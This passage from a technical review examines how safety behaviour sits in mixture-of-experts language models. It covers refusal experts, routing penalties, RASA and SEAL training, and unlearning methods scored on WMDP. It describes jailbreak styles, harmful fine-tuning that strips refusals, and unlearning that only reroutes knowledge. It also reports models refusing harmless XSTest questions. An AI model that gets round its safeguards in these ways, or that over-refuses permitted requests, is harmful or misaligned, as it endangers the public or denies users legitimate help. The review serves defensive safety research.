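The same study tested whether the routing gap identifies the experts that influence refusal. It compared directions from experts with large gaps against directions from randomly chosen experts with smaller gaps. In gpt-oss-20b, the experts with large gaps had significantly more influence on refusals under all three system prompts. In OLMoE, the two groups did not differ significantly. In Mixtral, the random experts had more influence on average under both safety prompts, which fits the suspicion that Siddiky's result didn't depend on the particular experts.

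In each of the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the researchers also found the expert whose direction most resembled the full refusal direction in its layer. These experts ranked from first to 288th by routing gap. Only two of the nine, both in Mixtral, had gaps large enough to be listed as candidate safety experts.

One reason may be that these gaps count only the top expert for each token, although in gpt-oss-20b the fourth-ranked expert has nearly as much weight as the first. The entropy of the gaps is low when a few experts account for most of the difference, and it rose by 38% on average when the researchers counted all four. Some rise is expected when more experts are counted. Still, a list of safety experts isn't reliable if it depends on ignoring three of the four experts selected for each token.

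Marbut and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the distinction in *SAFEx* between experts that detect harm and experts that produce the refusal. They measured routing on the last five tokens of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the routing gaps they found may point to the experts that detect harm.

### When the experts matter

*SafeStart* adds evidence about when the number of experts matters. In the three models that became less safe with fewer experts, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used the usual number for the prompt and the first generated token, then switched to the smaller number. This left at most 0.9 points of the increase in harmful answers. On 889 new requests, using the usual number for the prompt and the first eight tokens reduced the increase from 5.8–21.4 points to 0.6–2.6 points.

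The choice between refusing and answering therefore seems to depend mostly on what experts do before the reply is more than a few words long. To look for refusal experts, researchers could count selections only on the last tokens of the prompt and the first tokens of the reply, instead of on the whole reply as in *SAFEx*. This would give less weight to experts that merely help to word a refusal. However, the timing result comes from reducing the number of experts in general, and nobody has repeated it with a named set of safety experts.

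### Making a model use its refusal experts

If certain experts promote refusals, using them more should make a model safer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested this in six models in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. They looked for experts that run more often on the text of a refusal than on a harmful answer to the same request. They then made the router select between 5 and 20 of these experts on every token, without suppressing any others. The table shows the percentage of replies that an automatic classifier judged safe before and after this change. The jailbreak column covers 60 requests, the next two columns cover 100 each, and the AdvBench column covers 500. Fluency is a score out of 100 given by another language model.

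| Model | Jailbreak | TDC 2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99 → 99 |
| OLMoE | 97 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
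| gpt-oss-120b | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 |

In 14 of the 24 safety comparisons, the model already scored 100 and could not improve. The largest gain was 20 points for Qwen3, or about 12 of the 60 jailbreak requests, and the model still responded unsafely to nearly three quarters of the 60. Mixtral improved on all four tests, by 3 to 14 points. It had the most room to improve across the tests and the most experts switched on.

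This experiment shows that the chosen experts can push a model toward safe replies, but it doesn't show that the model's refusals normally depend on them. The experts may work mainly by making refusal phrases more likely. Fayyaz and colleagues identified them using a dozen stock refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and in Qwen3 the word "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most associated with refusals. If the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses, making "Sorry" more likely could be enough to cause a refusal, even if the experts carry no information about harm. The paper compares the chosen experts with random ones only when steering toward unsafe replies, so it's unclear how much safer a model would become with random experts switched on.

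The reported side effects were small. Fluency fell by at most one point, and every model still complied with all 100 harmless instructions that contained alarming verbs, such as a question about how to "capture" precious moments. But the fluency judge was told to ignore factual accuracy and task success, and the safety experiments didn't test knowledge, mathematics or coding. Forcing an expert on could plausibly harm these abilities, because on every token it may replace an expert that the router would otherwise have chosen. In a separate test on Qwen3, Fayyaz and colleagues found that fluency declined much sooner when they forced more experts on than when they switched more off.

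## Evidence from safety training: changing the router, selected experts or always-active experts

Suppression experiments test whether a model refuses less often when certain experts are unavailable. In safety training, researchers change one part of an MoE model and check whether the model refuses harmful requests more reliably. They have tried changing the routing, selected routed experts and always-active experts. Safety scores improved in all three cases, with small measured drawbacks, but it is less clear why they improved.

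### Keeping harmful requests on their original routes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often by a customer who needs it for a particular task. It can weaken refusals even if the customer's data are harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, attribute this loss in MoE models to a selection shift: after fine-tuning, the router no longer sends harmful requests to the experts that the original model used for them. They measure the shift at the last token of a harmful request as

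drift = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), summed over all experts in a layer,

where pᵢ is the share that the original router gives to expert i, and qᵢ is its share after fine-tuning. If the shares of four experts change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift is 0.25. If nothing changes, it is zero.

The SafeMoE method adds a penalty on this drift. Most training steps train the model on the customer's task as usual. Once per pass through the data, the method takes steps that reduce the average drift across layers on 100 harmful instructions. This lengthens training by about 2%.

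In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples of a task (summarising dialogues or writing database queries) mixed with 500 harmful examples. The harmfulness score in the table is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that an automatic classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model and task | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty | Task score without → with the penalty |
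|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 | 49.3 → 48.9 |
| OLMoE, queries | 0 | 64 | 17 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 | 50.4 → 50.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, queries | 3 | 37 | 1 | 70.2 → 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 | 52.0 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, queries | 0 | 72 | 4 | 70.1 → 69.1 |

The task score never fell by more than a point because the researchers chose the strongest penalty that lowered it by no more than 1%, so the amount of safety kept within that limit is more informative. In five larger models fine-tuned on harmful examples alone, the penalty lowered harmfulness from 67–84% to 2–8%. Four of these models stayed within two points of their original score on a version of MMLU. The fifth, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 85.4 to 79.6 with the penalty and to 77.5 without it.

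It is uncertain whether the penalty works by keeping particular experts in use. Kim and colleagues found that routing drift and harmfulness rose together during fine-tuning, but almost anything that grows with training would correlate with harmfulness. In the main experiments, fine-tuning also left the router and experts unchanged, because it applied low-rank adaptation (LoRA) only to attention. LoRA leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two much smaller trained matrices. Routing drifted because attention passed different hidden states to the unchanged router, so the penalty could reduce drift only by bringing those hidden states back toward their original values. The same hidden states also feed later attention and any always-active experts, so refusals may have survived for reasons unrelated to which experts ran.

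One way to test whether changes in expert selection cause the loss of refusals would be to take a model that stopped refusing after ordinary fine-tuning and force it to use its original routing on harmful requests. If refusals returned, expert selection would be the cause. Another test would be to penalise changes during fine-tuning in a random subspace of the hidden state with as many dimensions as the subspace that affects routing, which in OLMoE has 64 of the 2,048 dimensions.

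The penalty also preserves a model's existing safety but adds little to it. When Liang and colleagues, whose own method is described below, applied it to OLMoE, the share of harmless replies to three types of jailbreak rose only from 47% to 53%, from 10% to 18%, and from 24% to 30%. Because the penalty has to run during fine-tuning, a company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use it, but it can't protect an open model that someone else fine-tunes without it.

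Two different methods are called SafeMoE. The routing penalty comes from a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference whose title begins with *SafeMoE*. *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a method that starts with a model that has no experts, trains small LoRA modules on harmful answers, and then trains a router to combine these modules into safe, informative replies. Its experts hold unsafe material on purpose, and its results are not evidence about whether the routing penalty works.

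### Training selected experts

Other researchers change the experts themselves. *SAFEx* includes an early version, applying LoRA updates to its detection and control groups. In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) regard the concentration of safety in a few experts as a weakness. Their method spreads safety functions over more experts, choosing those that can perform them with the least harm to other abilities, and then trains the router to use them.

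The most detailed tests come from Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. Their method, RASA, trains experts and routing separately. In each of three rounds, it

1. pairs plain harmful requests that the model refuses with jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answers;
2. gives every expert a score, equal to its selection frequency on the jailbreaks minus its frequency on the plain requests;
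3. trains the experts with the highest scores to refuse the jailbreaks, with the router and all other experts frozen; and
4. freezes the experts and trains the router to treat jailbreaks more like the plain requests, using the same kind of divergence as SafeMoE.

Liang and colleagues use "safety-critical" for the experts RASA selects, which are more active when safety fails. This is almost the opposite of what the term means elsewhere. An expert that runs on 30% of jailbreak tokens and 10% of plain ones scores 0.20 and is a candidate for RASA. An expert with the reverse pattern is a candidate for the control group in *SAFEx*, whose experts are supposed to produce refusals.

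After training on three styles of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 98–100% of new requests in those styles, up from 10–47%. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 100%, up from 4–9%. Most scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning changed by less than five points, and the larger changes were gains. Training on only one style gave much narrower protection. Qwen3 trained on persuasive jailbreaks resisted all persuasive jailbreaks but none that scrambled the text. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns still succeeded against OLMoE about 80% of the time, and about half the time after the researchers extended RASA to conversations.

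### Does ordinary safety training only reroute requests?

Liang and colleagues designed RASA to avoid what they call an alignment shortcut. Ordinary safety training can change all the weights at once, and it has little left to correct once the model refuses. If the router learns to send jailbreaks to experts that already support refusal, the model's safety score improves, but the experts that would have helped write a harmful answer change little. A new jailbreak that reaches those experts might still work.

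To test for this, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while processing each jailbreak. They then forced the trained models to use the same experts while processing it. The table shows the percentage of harmless replies.

| Jailbreak style | Original model | All weights trained | All weights trained, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
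| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested stories | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

With its original routing restored, the fully trained model kept between 27% and 49% of its improvement. Some experts must therefore have changed in useful ways, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, but most of the improvement depended on the new routing.

This doesn't prove that the model had learned to avoid unsafe experts. When the router and experts train together, each adapts to the other, and forcing the old routing on the new experts breaks that match. RASA's experts were trained with the original routing, so the test didn't create the same mismatch for them. The fully trained model also still used the supposedly unsafe experts only 15–18% less often than the original did. Testing the fully trained model on mathematics problems with the original routing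 would help. If its accuracy also dropped sharply, the mismatch would be a better explanation than a shortcut specific to safety.

### What selecting the experts achieves

The researchers also tested whether RASA had selected the right experts. Restoring the selected experts' original weights cut harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts left the rate at 92%. This comparison is limited because RASA trains only the experts it selects. Restoring an untrained expert changes nothing, so the result mainly confirms that RASA's effect is in the weights it changed. Copying only the trained experts into the original model raised harmless replies from 10% to 74%, which suggests that the experts account for most of the improvement and the router for the rest.

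A more useful experiment trained random experts from the start. These models also learned to resist the jailbreak style used in training, so adding refusals doesn't require any particular experts. But they refused many more harmless requests. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The figures for random experts and full training come from adding the reported changes to RASA's results.

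| Model and training style | Original | RASA | Random experts | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, scrambled text | 17% | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| OLMoE, nested stories | 17% | 12% | 84% | 100% |
| OLMoE, persuasion | 17% | 24% | 93% | 74% |
| Qwen3, scrambled text | 5% | 12% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3, nested stories | 5% | 9% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen3, persuasion | 5% | 16% | 59% | 97% |

RASA's advantage may come from picking experts that run more on jailbreak wording than on plain wording. The questions in XSTest are short and plain, so they may use those experts less. This would also explain why protection against one style of jailbreak often doesn't carry over to another. Training random experts or all weights produced models that resisted unfamiliar styles better, but a model that refuses nearly everything would also resist them.

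The fully trained models do not represent normal safety training well. RASA's training examples all end in refusals, and the fully trained models seem to have used the same kind. One of the fully trained OLMoE models refused every question in XSTest and scored 1% on school mathematics, compared with 64% under RASA. Developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers to prevent this. RASA also increased over-refusal when it trained on all three styles together, from 5% to 24% in Qwen3 and from 17% to 24% in OLMoE.

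RASA's selectivity is also doubtful. During training on OLMoE, it selected a total of 234 to 265 different experts, depending on the jailbreak style, and 86–96% of them were in the first four layers. Those layers have 256 experts, so RASA must have trained roughly 80% or more of them. It may therefore avoid over-refusal by training early layers rather than by finding special experts within them. Random experts from the same four layers would have been a better comparison than random experts from the whole model.

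Liang and colleagues report that the experts selected for different jailbreak styles overlap by 31–38% of their combined number, about five times the 7% expected by chance. That chance level assumes that selections can come from any layer. If each set has the same concentration, with about 90% of its experts in the first four layers, two unrelated sets of 128 experts would overlap by about 26%.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same model. Fine-tuning shifted routing most in OLMoE's upper layers, and applying the penalty only to the upper half preserved refusals about as well as applying it to all layers. They measured the effect of fine-tuning, whereas the other study measured the effect of jailbreak wording. Still, using the two results to locate OLMoE's safety behaviour would give contradictory answers.

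### Safety neurons in experts that always run

Routing penalties and RASA's scores don't apply to always-active experts, so any difference in how these experts respond to harmful and benign prompts has to be found in their neurons. Meng and colleagues count a neuron as a safety neuron if the difference in its average activity between the two kinds of prompt is more than two standard deviations above the average difference in that expert. They compare the density of safety neurons (their share of all neurons) in always-active and routed experts. The ratio is 0.63 in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.86 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 0.88 in DeepSeekMoE and 0.89 in the 30-billion-parameter GLM-4.7-Flash.

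Meng and colleagues conclude that always-active experts and routed experts have similar densities of safety-relevant neurons. But the definition of a safety-relevant neuron makes similar densities likely whatever the experts do, because it compares each neuron only with others in the same expert. If the differences between harmful and benign prompts were pure noise, normally distributed around zero, about 4.5% of the neurons in any expert would still count as safety-relevant. An expert with large differences could have the same density as one with tiny differences.

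The paper's suppression results are better evidence of what these neurons do. The table shows how often the original models complied with harmful requests with all neurons active, and the highest compliance rate found after switching off safety neurons in one type of expert.

| Model | All neurons working | Always-active experts' safety neurons off | Routed experts' safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
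| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 14.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% |

Switching off the safety neurons in always-active experts made one of the four models, Qwen1.5-MoE, more compliant, but only by five points. In the other three, either refusals hardly depended on these neurons or other parts of the model compensated for their loss. Switching off neurons in routed experts had a larger effect in three models, but routed experts also have many more neurons to switch off. Neither change made a difference in Qwen3.5.

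### Training the always-active experts

If refusals don't depend much on always-active experts to begin with, these experts might still be a good place to add safety, because no jailbreak can steer a token around them. This is the reasoning behind SEAL. It trains only the always-active experts, using 41,251 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one safe and one unsafe. The training method, direct preference optimization, minimises

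L = −log σ(β[log(π(s)/π₀(s)) − log(π(u)/π₀(u))]),

where π(s) and π(u) are the probabilities that the model gives to the safe and unsafe response, π₀ is the same for the original model, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely, relative to the original model, and the unsafe one less likely.

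Meng and colleagues again use LoRA. At rank 64, LoRA trains 64 × (2,048 + 1,408) values for a matrix that turns 2,048 numbers into 1,408. DeepSeekMoE has three such matrices in each of its two always-active experts in 27 layers, so SEAL trains 35.8 million values, or 0.22% of the model. Across the four models, SEAL trains between 0.06% and 0.25% of each model.

The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with before and after SEAL. For malicious fine-tuning, the researchers trained both versions on 300 harmful examples and then tested them. The last column is the average score on five capability benchmarks.

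| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After malicious fine-tuning | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

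SEAL worked well against plain harmful requests, especially in DeepSeekMoE, which was the least safe to begin with. It was less effective against jailbreaks. Malicious fine-tuning undid most of the protection in DeepSeekMoE, which then answered 86.5% of harmful requests. This was a harder test than SafeMoE's, because SafeMoE's penalty was active during the harmful fine-tuning and SEAL had no such safeguard.

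A variant called SEAL++ adds a penalty for changing the safety neurons already in the always-active experts. It performed much like SEAL on harmful requests and jailbreaks. After malicious fine-tuning, it did better than SEAL in Qwen3.5 (33.8% compliance) but worse in GLM (58.5%). SEAL++ also reduced capability the most, by 1.4 points in GLM.

Some individual benchmark scores changed more than the averages. SEAL raised Qwen3.5's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 36.5 to 44.9. The model's score on PopQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 32.5 to 29.7. Without TruthfulQA, its average would have dropped by 1.1 points instead of rising by 0.8. Meng and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal. Such a test is needed because, as the experiments with RASA show, a model can score well on harmful requests and capability benchmarks while refusing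 many harmless questions.

To test whether the location of training matters, the researchers trained routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE with the same method. Training three per layer, with a roughly similar number of trained values, lowered compliance with harmful requests from 27.5% to 22.2%. Training ten per layer lowered it to 18.8%, and training only the always-active experts with SEAL++ lowered it to 13.1%. Training the always-active experts together with three routed ones lowered it to 8.2%, but did worse on jailbreaks than training the always-active experts alone (61.8% against 56.5%).

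Much of this difference may come from how often the experts run. Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 routed experts per layer, so if routing were even, only about 19% of tokens would use at least one of three chosen experts. The always-active experts process every token, both in training and in use. Training them can therefore be an efficient way to add refusals, even if they had little to do with refusals before.

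The addition can also change how the rest of the model behaves. With the safety neurons in its routed experts switched off, Qwen3.5 complied with 5.9% of harmful requests before SEAL and 13.2% after. Meng and colleagues suggest that training the always-active expert altered the routing, and that this expert was too small to compensate. It has 512 neurons per layer, about a tenth as many as in Qwen1.5-MoE.

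### Why a cheap addition doesn't imply a cheap removal

SEAL's low capability cost might seem to suggest that developers can edit always-active experts safely. But SEAL only adds to them. If S(x) is the original output of an always-active expert, its output after training is

S(x) + Δ(x),

and the original weights are all still there. Switching the adapter off makes Δ zero and restores the original model exactly. Training can also choose Δ freely from a huge number of possible changes, and it needs to find only one that increases refusals without disturbing much else.

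Removal leaves far less choice, because the edit has to take out one particular function wherever the expert computes it. If ordinary tasks need the same function, no amount of training can make removing it harmless. Loss rose sharply when the DeepSeek team switched off an always-active expert, which shows how large the damage can be. That is an extreme case because the team removed the whole expert, but SEAL's results don't show how much damage a smaller removal would do.

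Adding refusals also does not remove what the model knows. After SEAL, DeepSeekMoE answered only 8.5% of harmful requests, but 300 harmful examples were enough to bring most of the answers back. That is probably too few to have taught the model the content of those answers, so it more likely still had the knowledge and had only learned not to use it.

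## Evidence from unlearning: removing a subject from the experts that handle it

Safety training mostly teaches a model not to use hazardous knowledge. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, through further training that makes the model worse at one subject and preserves its other abilities. In an MoE model, a developer might be able to confine the damage to the experts that handle the subject. But the training can also change the router so that it sends the subject's text to other experts, so a low score on a test of the subject doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

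### The forget term and the retain term

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as research papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay as good as it was, often Wikipedia articles. Training minimises

L = L_forget + λ L_retain,

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The retain term is usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The common methods differ mainly in the forget term:

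- Gradient ascent uses the prediction loss with its sign reversed, so the forget text becomes less and less likely. It has no retain term.
- Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the forget text less likely than it was under the original model, but its loss can't fall below zero, so the pressure fades as the model forgets.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the hidden state in one layer instead of changing the predictions directly.

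RMU minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where h(x_f) and h(x_r) are the hidden states on forget and retain text, h₀ is the original model's hidden state, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. The first part drives every forget token towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps retain tokens where they were.

### WMDP and MMLU

Most of this research measures forgetting with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *ICCU* (2026) gives the current sizes as 1,273 for biology, 1,987 for cybersecurity and 408 for chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because a public test of the most dangerous facts would be dangerous. As a check,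 Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores near 25% probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative, since a model may answer the questions correctly but be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

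MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions, tests general ability. Like WMDP, it has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores close to 25% on both tests has lost nearly all of its general ability too, so its WMDP score is not evidence of targeted forgetting.

Unlearning can work well by these measures. Li and colleagues used a forerunner of RMU on Zephyr-7B, a model without experts. Its biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%, while its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Losses were larger in some neighbouring MMLU subjects. The model kept its ability in college biology and computer science but did much worse in virology and computer security.

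### Selection shift

In *SEUF* (November 2024), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues reported that the same methods did far more damage to MoE models. They tested Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The table shows accuracy after gradient ascent on different parts of the model.

| Parts trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP-Cyber | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP-Cyber | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
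|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

Gradient ascent has no retain term, so some loss of general ability is unsurprising. But Qwen1.5-MoE scored only 29.7% on MMLU after gradient difference and 35.6% after RMU, even though both methods have a retain term.

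To find out why, the researchers tracked which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite selected for the forget text. At first, about six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer received most of the tokens. As training went on, the selected experts overlapped less and less with the original ones. This happened even when the routers' weights were frozen, because changing an expert in one layer alters the hidden state that reaches the next router.

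Zhuang and colleagues call this a shortcut. Once the router sends cybersecurity text to experts that store little information about it, the forget loss falls, although the experts that store the knowledge have barely changed. Those experts no longer run on the forget text, so the forget term stops training them. It instead trains their replacements, which lose whatever they had learned.

The falling overlap fits this account but doesn't establish that the replacements suffered most of the damage. The routers-only row is more informative because every expert kept its original weights and the models still fell to chance on WMDP. Rerouting alone can therefore make a model appear to have forgotten a subject, though here it also ruined their MMLU scores.

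### One expert and an anchored router

SEUF, the remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose, trains only one expert in the entire model, together with its row of the router. To choose it, they run at least 100,000 tokens of forget text through the model and take the expert with the highest average routing weight. They then add an anchor loss,

L_anchor = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)², summed over the experts in the layer,

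where gᵢ is the routing weight of expert i, and aᵢ is 1 for the target expert and 0 for all others. Suppose four experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is the target. The loss is 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.70. If the weights change to 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to 0.22. The anchor thus doesn't preserve the original routing. It pushes the target expert's weight up, so that the router can't escape the edit by avoiding the expert.

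The table shows the results for Qwen1.5-MoE, which started at 41.9% on WMDP-Cyber and 59.8% on MMLU.

| Forget method | WMDP-Cyber, ordinary → SEUF | MMLU, ordinary → SEUF |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.5% → 29.9% | 33.9% → 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 29.6% → 24.5% | 29.7% → 53.0% |
| NPO | 34.5% → 32.0% | 46.1% → 54.7% |
| RMU | 26.1% → 25.4% | 35.6% → 53.5% |

SEUF changes just 0.06% of the model's parameters. Most of its benefit seems to come from training so little of the model, because the anchor hardly mattered in the one test that varied it. In that test, DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained to forget facts about 100 real people. It forgot them completely with or without the anchor, and it scored 54.9% on MMLU with the anchor and 54.4% without. All these results come from single runs.

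It is also unclear whether the knowledge was stored in the target expert. Zhuang and colleagues repeated the RMU experiment with a randomly chosen expert. This removed much less knowledge from Qwen1.5-MoE, with a WMDP score of 35.1% compared with 25.4% for the target expert. But in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using the random expert removed slightly more than using the target (27.2% against 28.6%), with a loss of 2.4 points on MMLU.

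One expert in one layer is unlikely to contain everything a model knows about cybersecurity. More likely, the edited expert disrupts the computation in later layers. RMU trains it to write a very large random vector into the hidden state whenever it processes the forget text, and later layers can make little use of the result. The information those layers store about the subject may be unchanged.

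### Keeping ordinary text on its original routes

In January 2026, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, took up the routing problem from the other side. They measure what happens to the routing of text that the model should still handle well. Their routing stability, for a given input and layer, is

RS = |before ∩ after| / |before ∪ after|,

the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time. They average it over the retain set and over all layers.

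Suppose a layer selects eight experts, and five of them are still selected after unlearning. Five experts are in both sets and 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 are in at least one, so RS is 5/11, or 0.45. If four remain, RS is 4/12, or 0.33. RS therefore falls faster than the share of experts that remain. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary gradient difference lowered RS to 0.21, so fewer than three of the eight experts were still the same.

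GRIP limits how training may change the router. An update u to an expert's row of router weights has to meet two conditions for the hidden states x of the retain set:

- u · x = 0 for every x on which the router originally selected the expert, so the score stays the same.
- u · x ≤ m for every other x, where m is the gap between the expert's score and the lowest selected score.

In the Mixtral example with eight scores, the selected experts scored 2.0 and 1.0, and the next highest score was 0.8. On that token, the top two scores must stay fixed, while the 0.8 can rise by up to 0.2 or fall by any amount. The same two experts therefore still run, but the router can still change somewhat on other text. All the experts can change freely.

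Checking every retain token at every step would take too much computation, so the method enforces the conditions approximately, on small batches. Training takes 1.71 times as long. A faster variant, which takes 1.21 times as long, corrects each router once, after ordinary unlearning finishes. It solves for the router weights that best reproduce the original scores on the retain set, given the model's new hidden states.

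The table shows MMLU accuracy in Qwen3-30B-A3B after removing cybersecurity knowledge, with routing stability in brackets. The original model scored about 70%. KL is gradient difference with a retain term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

| Forget method | Ordinary | SEUF | GRIP during training | GRIP correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 32% (0.21) | 44% (0.90) | 51% (0.94) | 55% (0.99) |
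| KL | 35% (0.42) | 49% (0.89) | 58% (0.94) | 59% (1.00) |
| NPO | 48% (0.45) | 53% (0.91) | 62% (0.97) | 59% (0.99) |
| RMU | 35% (0.43) | 58% (0.89) | 65% (0.96) | 66% (0.99) |

Zhu and colleagues trained each version until its WMDP score roughly matched the ordinary method's, mostly 24–28%. The exception was NPO, where scores stopped falling at 33% for the ordinary version and 34% for SEUF, while the GRIP versions reached 29% and 25%.

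The last column casts doubt on part of the explanation by Zhuang's team. If ordinary unlearning had ruined the experts that general questions need, correcting the router afterwards couldn't have repaired them. But with RMU, the correction brought MMLU to 66%, compared with 35% under the ordinary method. Much of the apparent damage must have come from sending ordinary text to the wrong experts. The researchers matched the runs by WMDP score, so the runs may have differed in length, but that is unlikely to account for 31 points.

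Stable routing alone isn't enough to preserve MMLU scores. With SEUF, routing stability was nearly the same across all four forget methods, but MMLU scores ranged from 44% to 58%. Under RMU, freezing the router's weights raised stability from 0.43 to 0.57, but the MMLU score fell from 35% to 32%.

### Experts that the retain set rarely uses

A third problem lies in the retain term. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, published in June, point out that a retain token can protect an expert only if the router sends it there. Under gradient difference, the total gradient that an expert receives is

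−p_f G_f + λ p_r G_r,

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and G_f and G_r are the average gradients from those tokens.

A single λ may not suit every expert. For example, if the average gradients are equally large and λ is 1, an expert that the router selects for 30% of forget tokens and 3% of retain tokens has ten times as much pressure to forget as protection. Raising λ to 10 would balance the two for this expert. But an expert selected for 5% of forget tokens and 20% of retain tokens already has four times as much protection as pressure, and would then have 40 times as much.

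The usual retain set makes this worse. Li and colleagues got better results with general Wikipedia text than with harmless text on biology or computing, which tended to restore the forgotten material. In an MoE model, text so different from the forget set goes to different experts, so the experts that unlearning changes most get the least protection.

TRACE, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, first selects the experts to train. It picks every expert whose p_f is above the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles, a standard rule for outliers. If the quartiles were 3% and 9%, the cut-off would be 9 + 1.5 × 6 = 18%. The rest of the model stays frozen.

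The second step gives some retain tokens more weight. With 1,000 retain tokens, the expert that handles 30% of forget tokens and 3% of retain tokens processes 30 of them. If each of those counts ten times, their weighted share is 300/1,000, the same as the expert's share of forget tokens. This strengthens the protection without broadening it, because the expert still processes only the same 30 retain tokens.

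TRACE chooses the weights αᵢ, none of them below 1, by minimising

Σ (weighted retain share − p_f)² + γ Σ (αᵢ − 1)²,

where the first sum runs over the selected experts and the second over the retain tokens. Taken literally, this formula hardly changes the weights. With γ = 0.1, the lowest value in the paper's sensitivity test, the best weight for the 30 tokens would be 1.003 instead of 10. The experiments may have scaled the penalty differently. Otherwise the weights stayed nearly uniform, which would explain why the results barely changed as γ rose from 0.1 to 10.

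The results on WMDP suggest that the choice of experts matters much more than the weights. The table gives the average score on biology and cybersecurity, followed by the MMLU score. ESFT, originally a fine-tuning method, trains the most heavily used experts in every layer.

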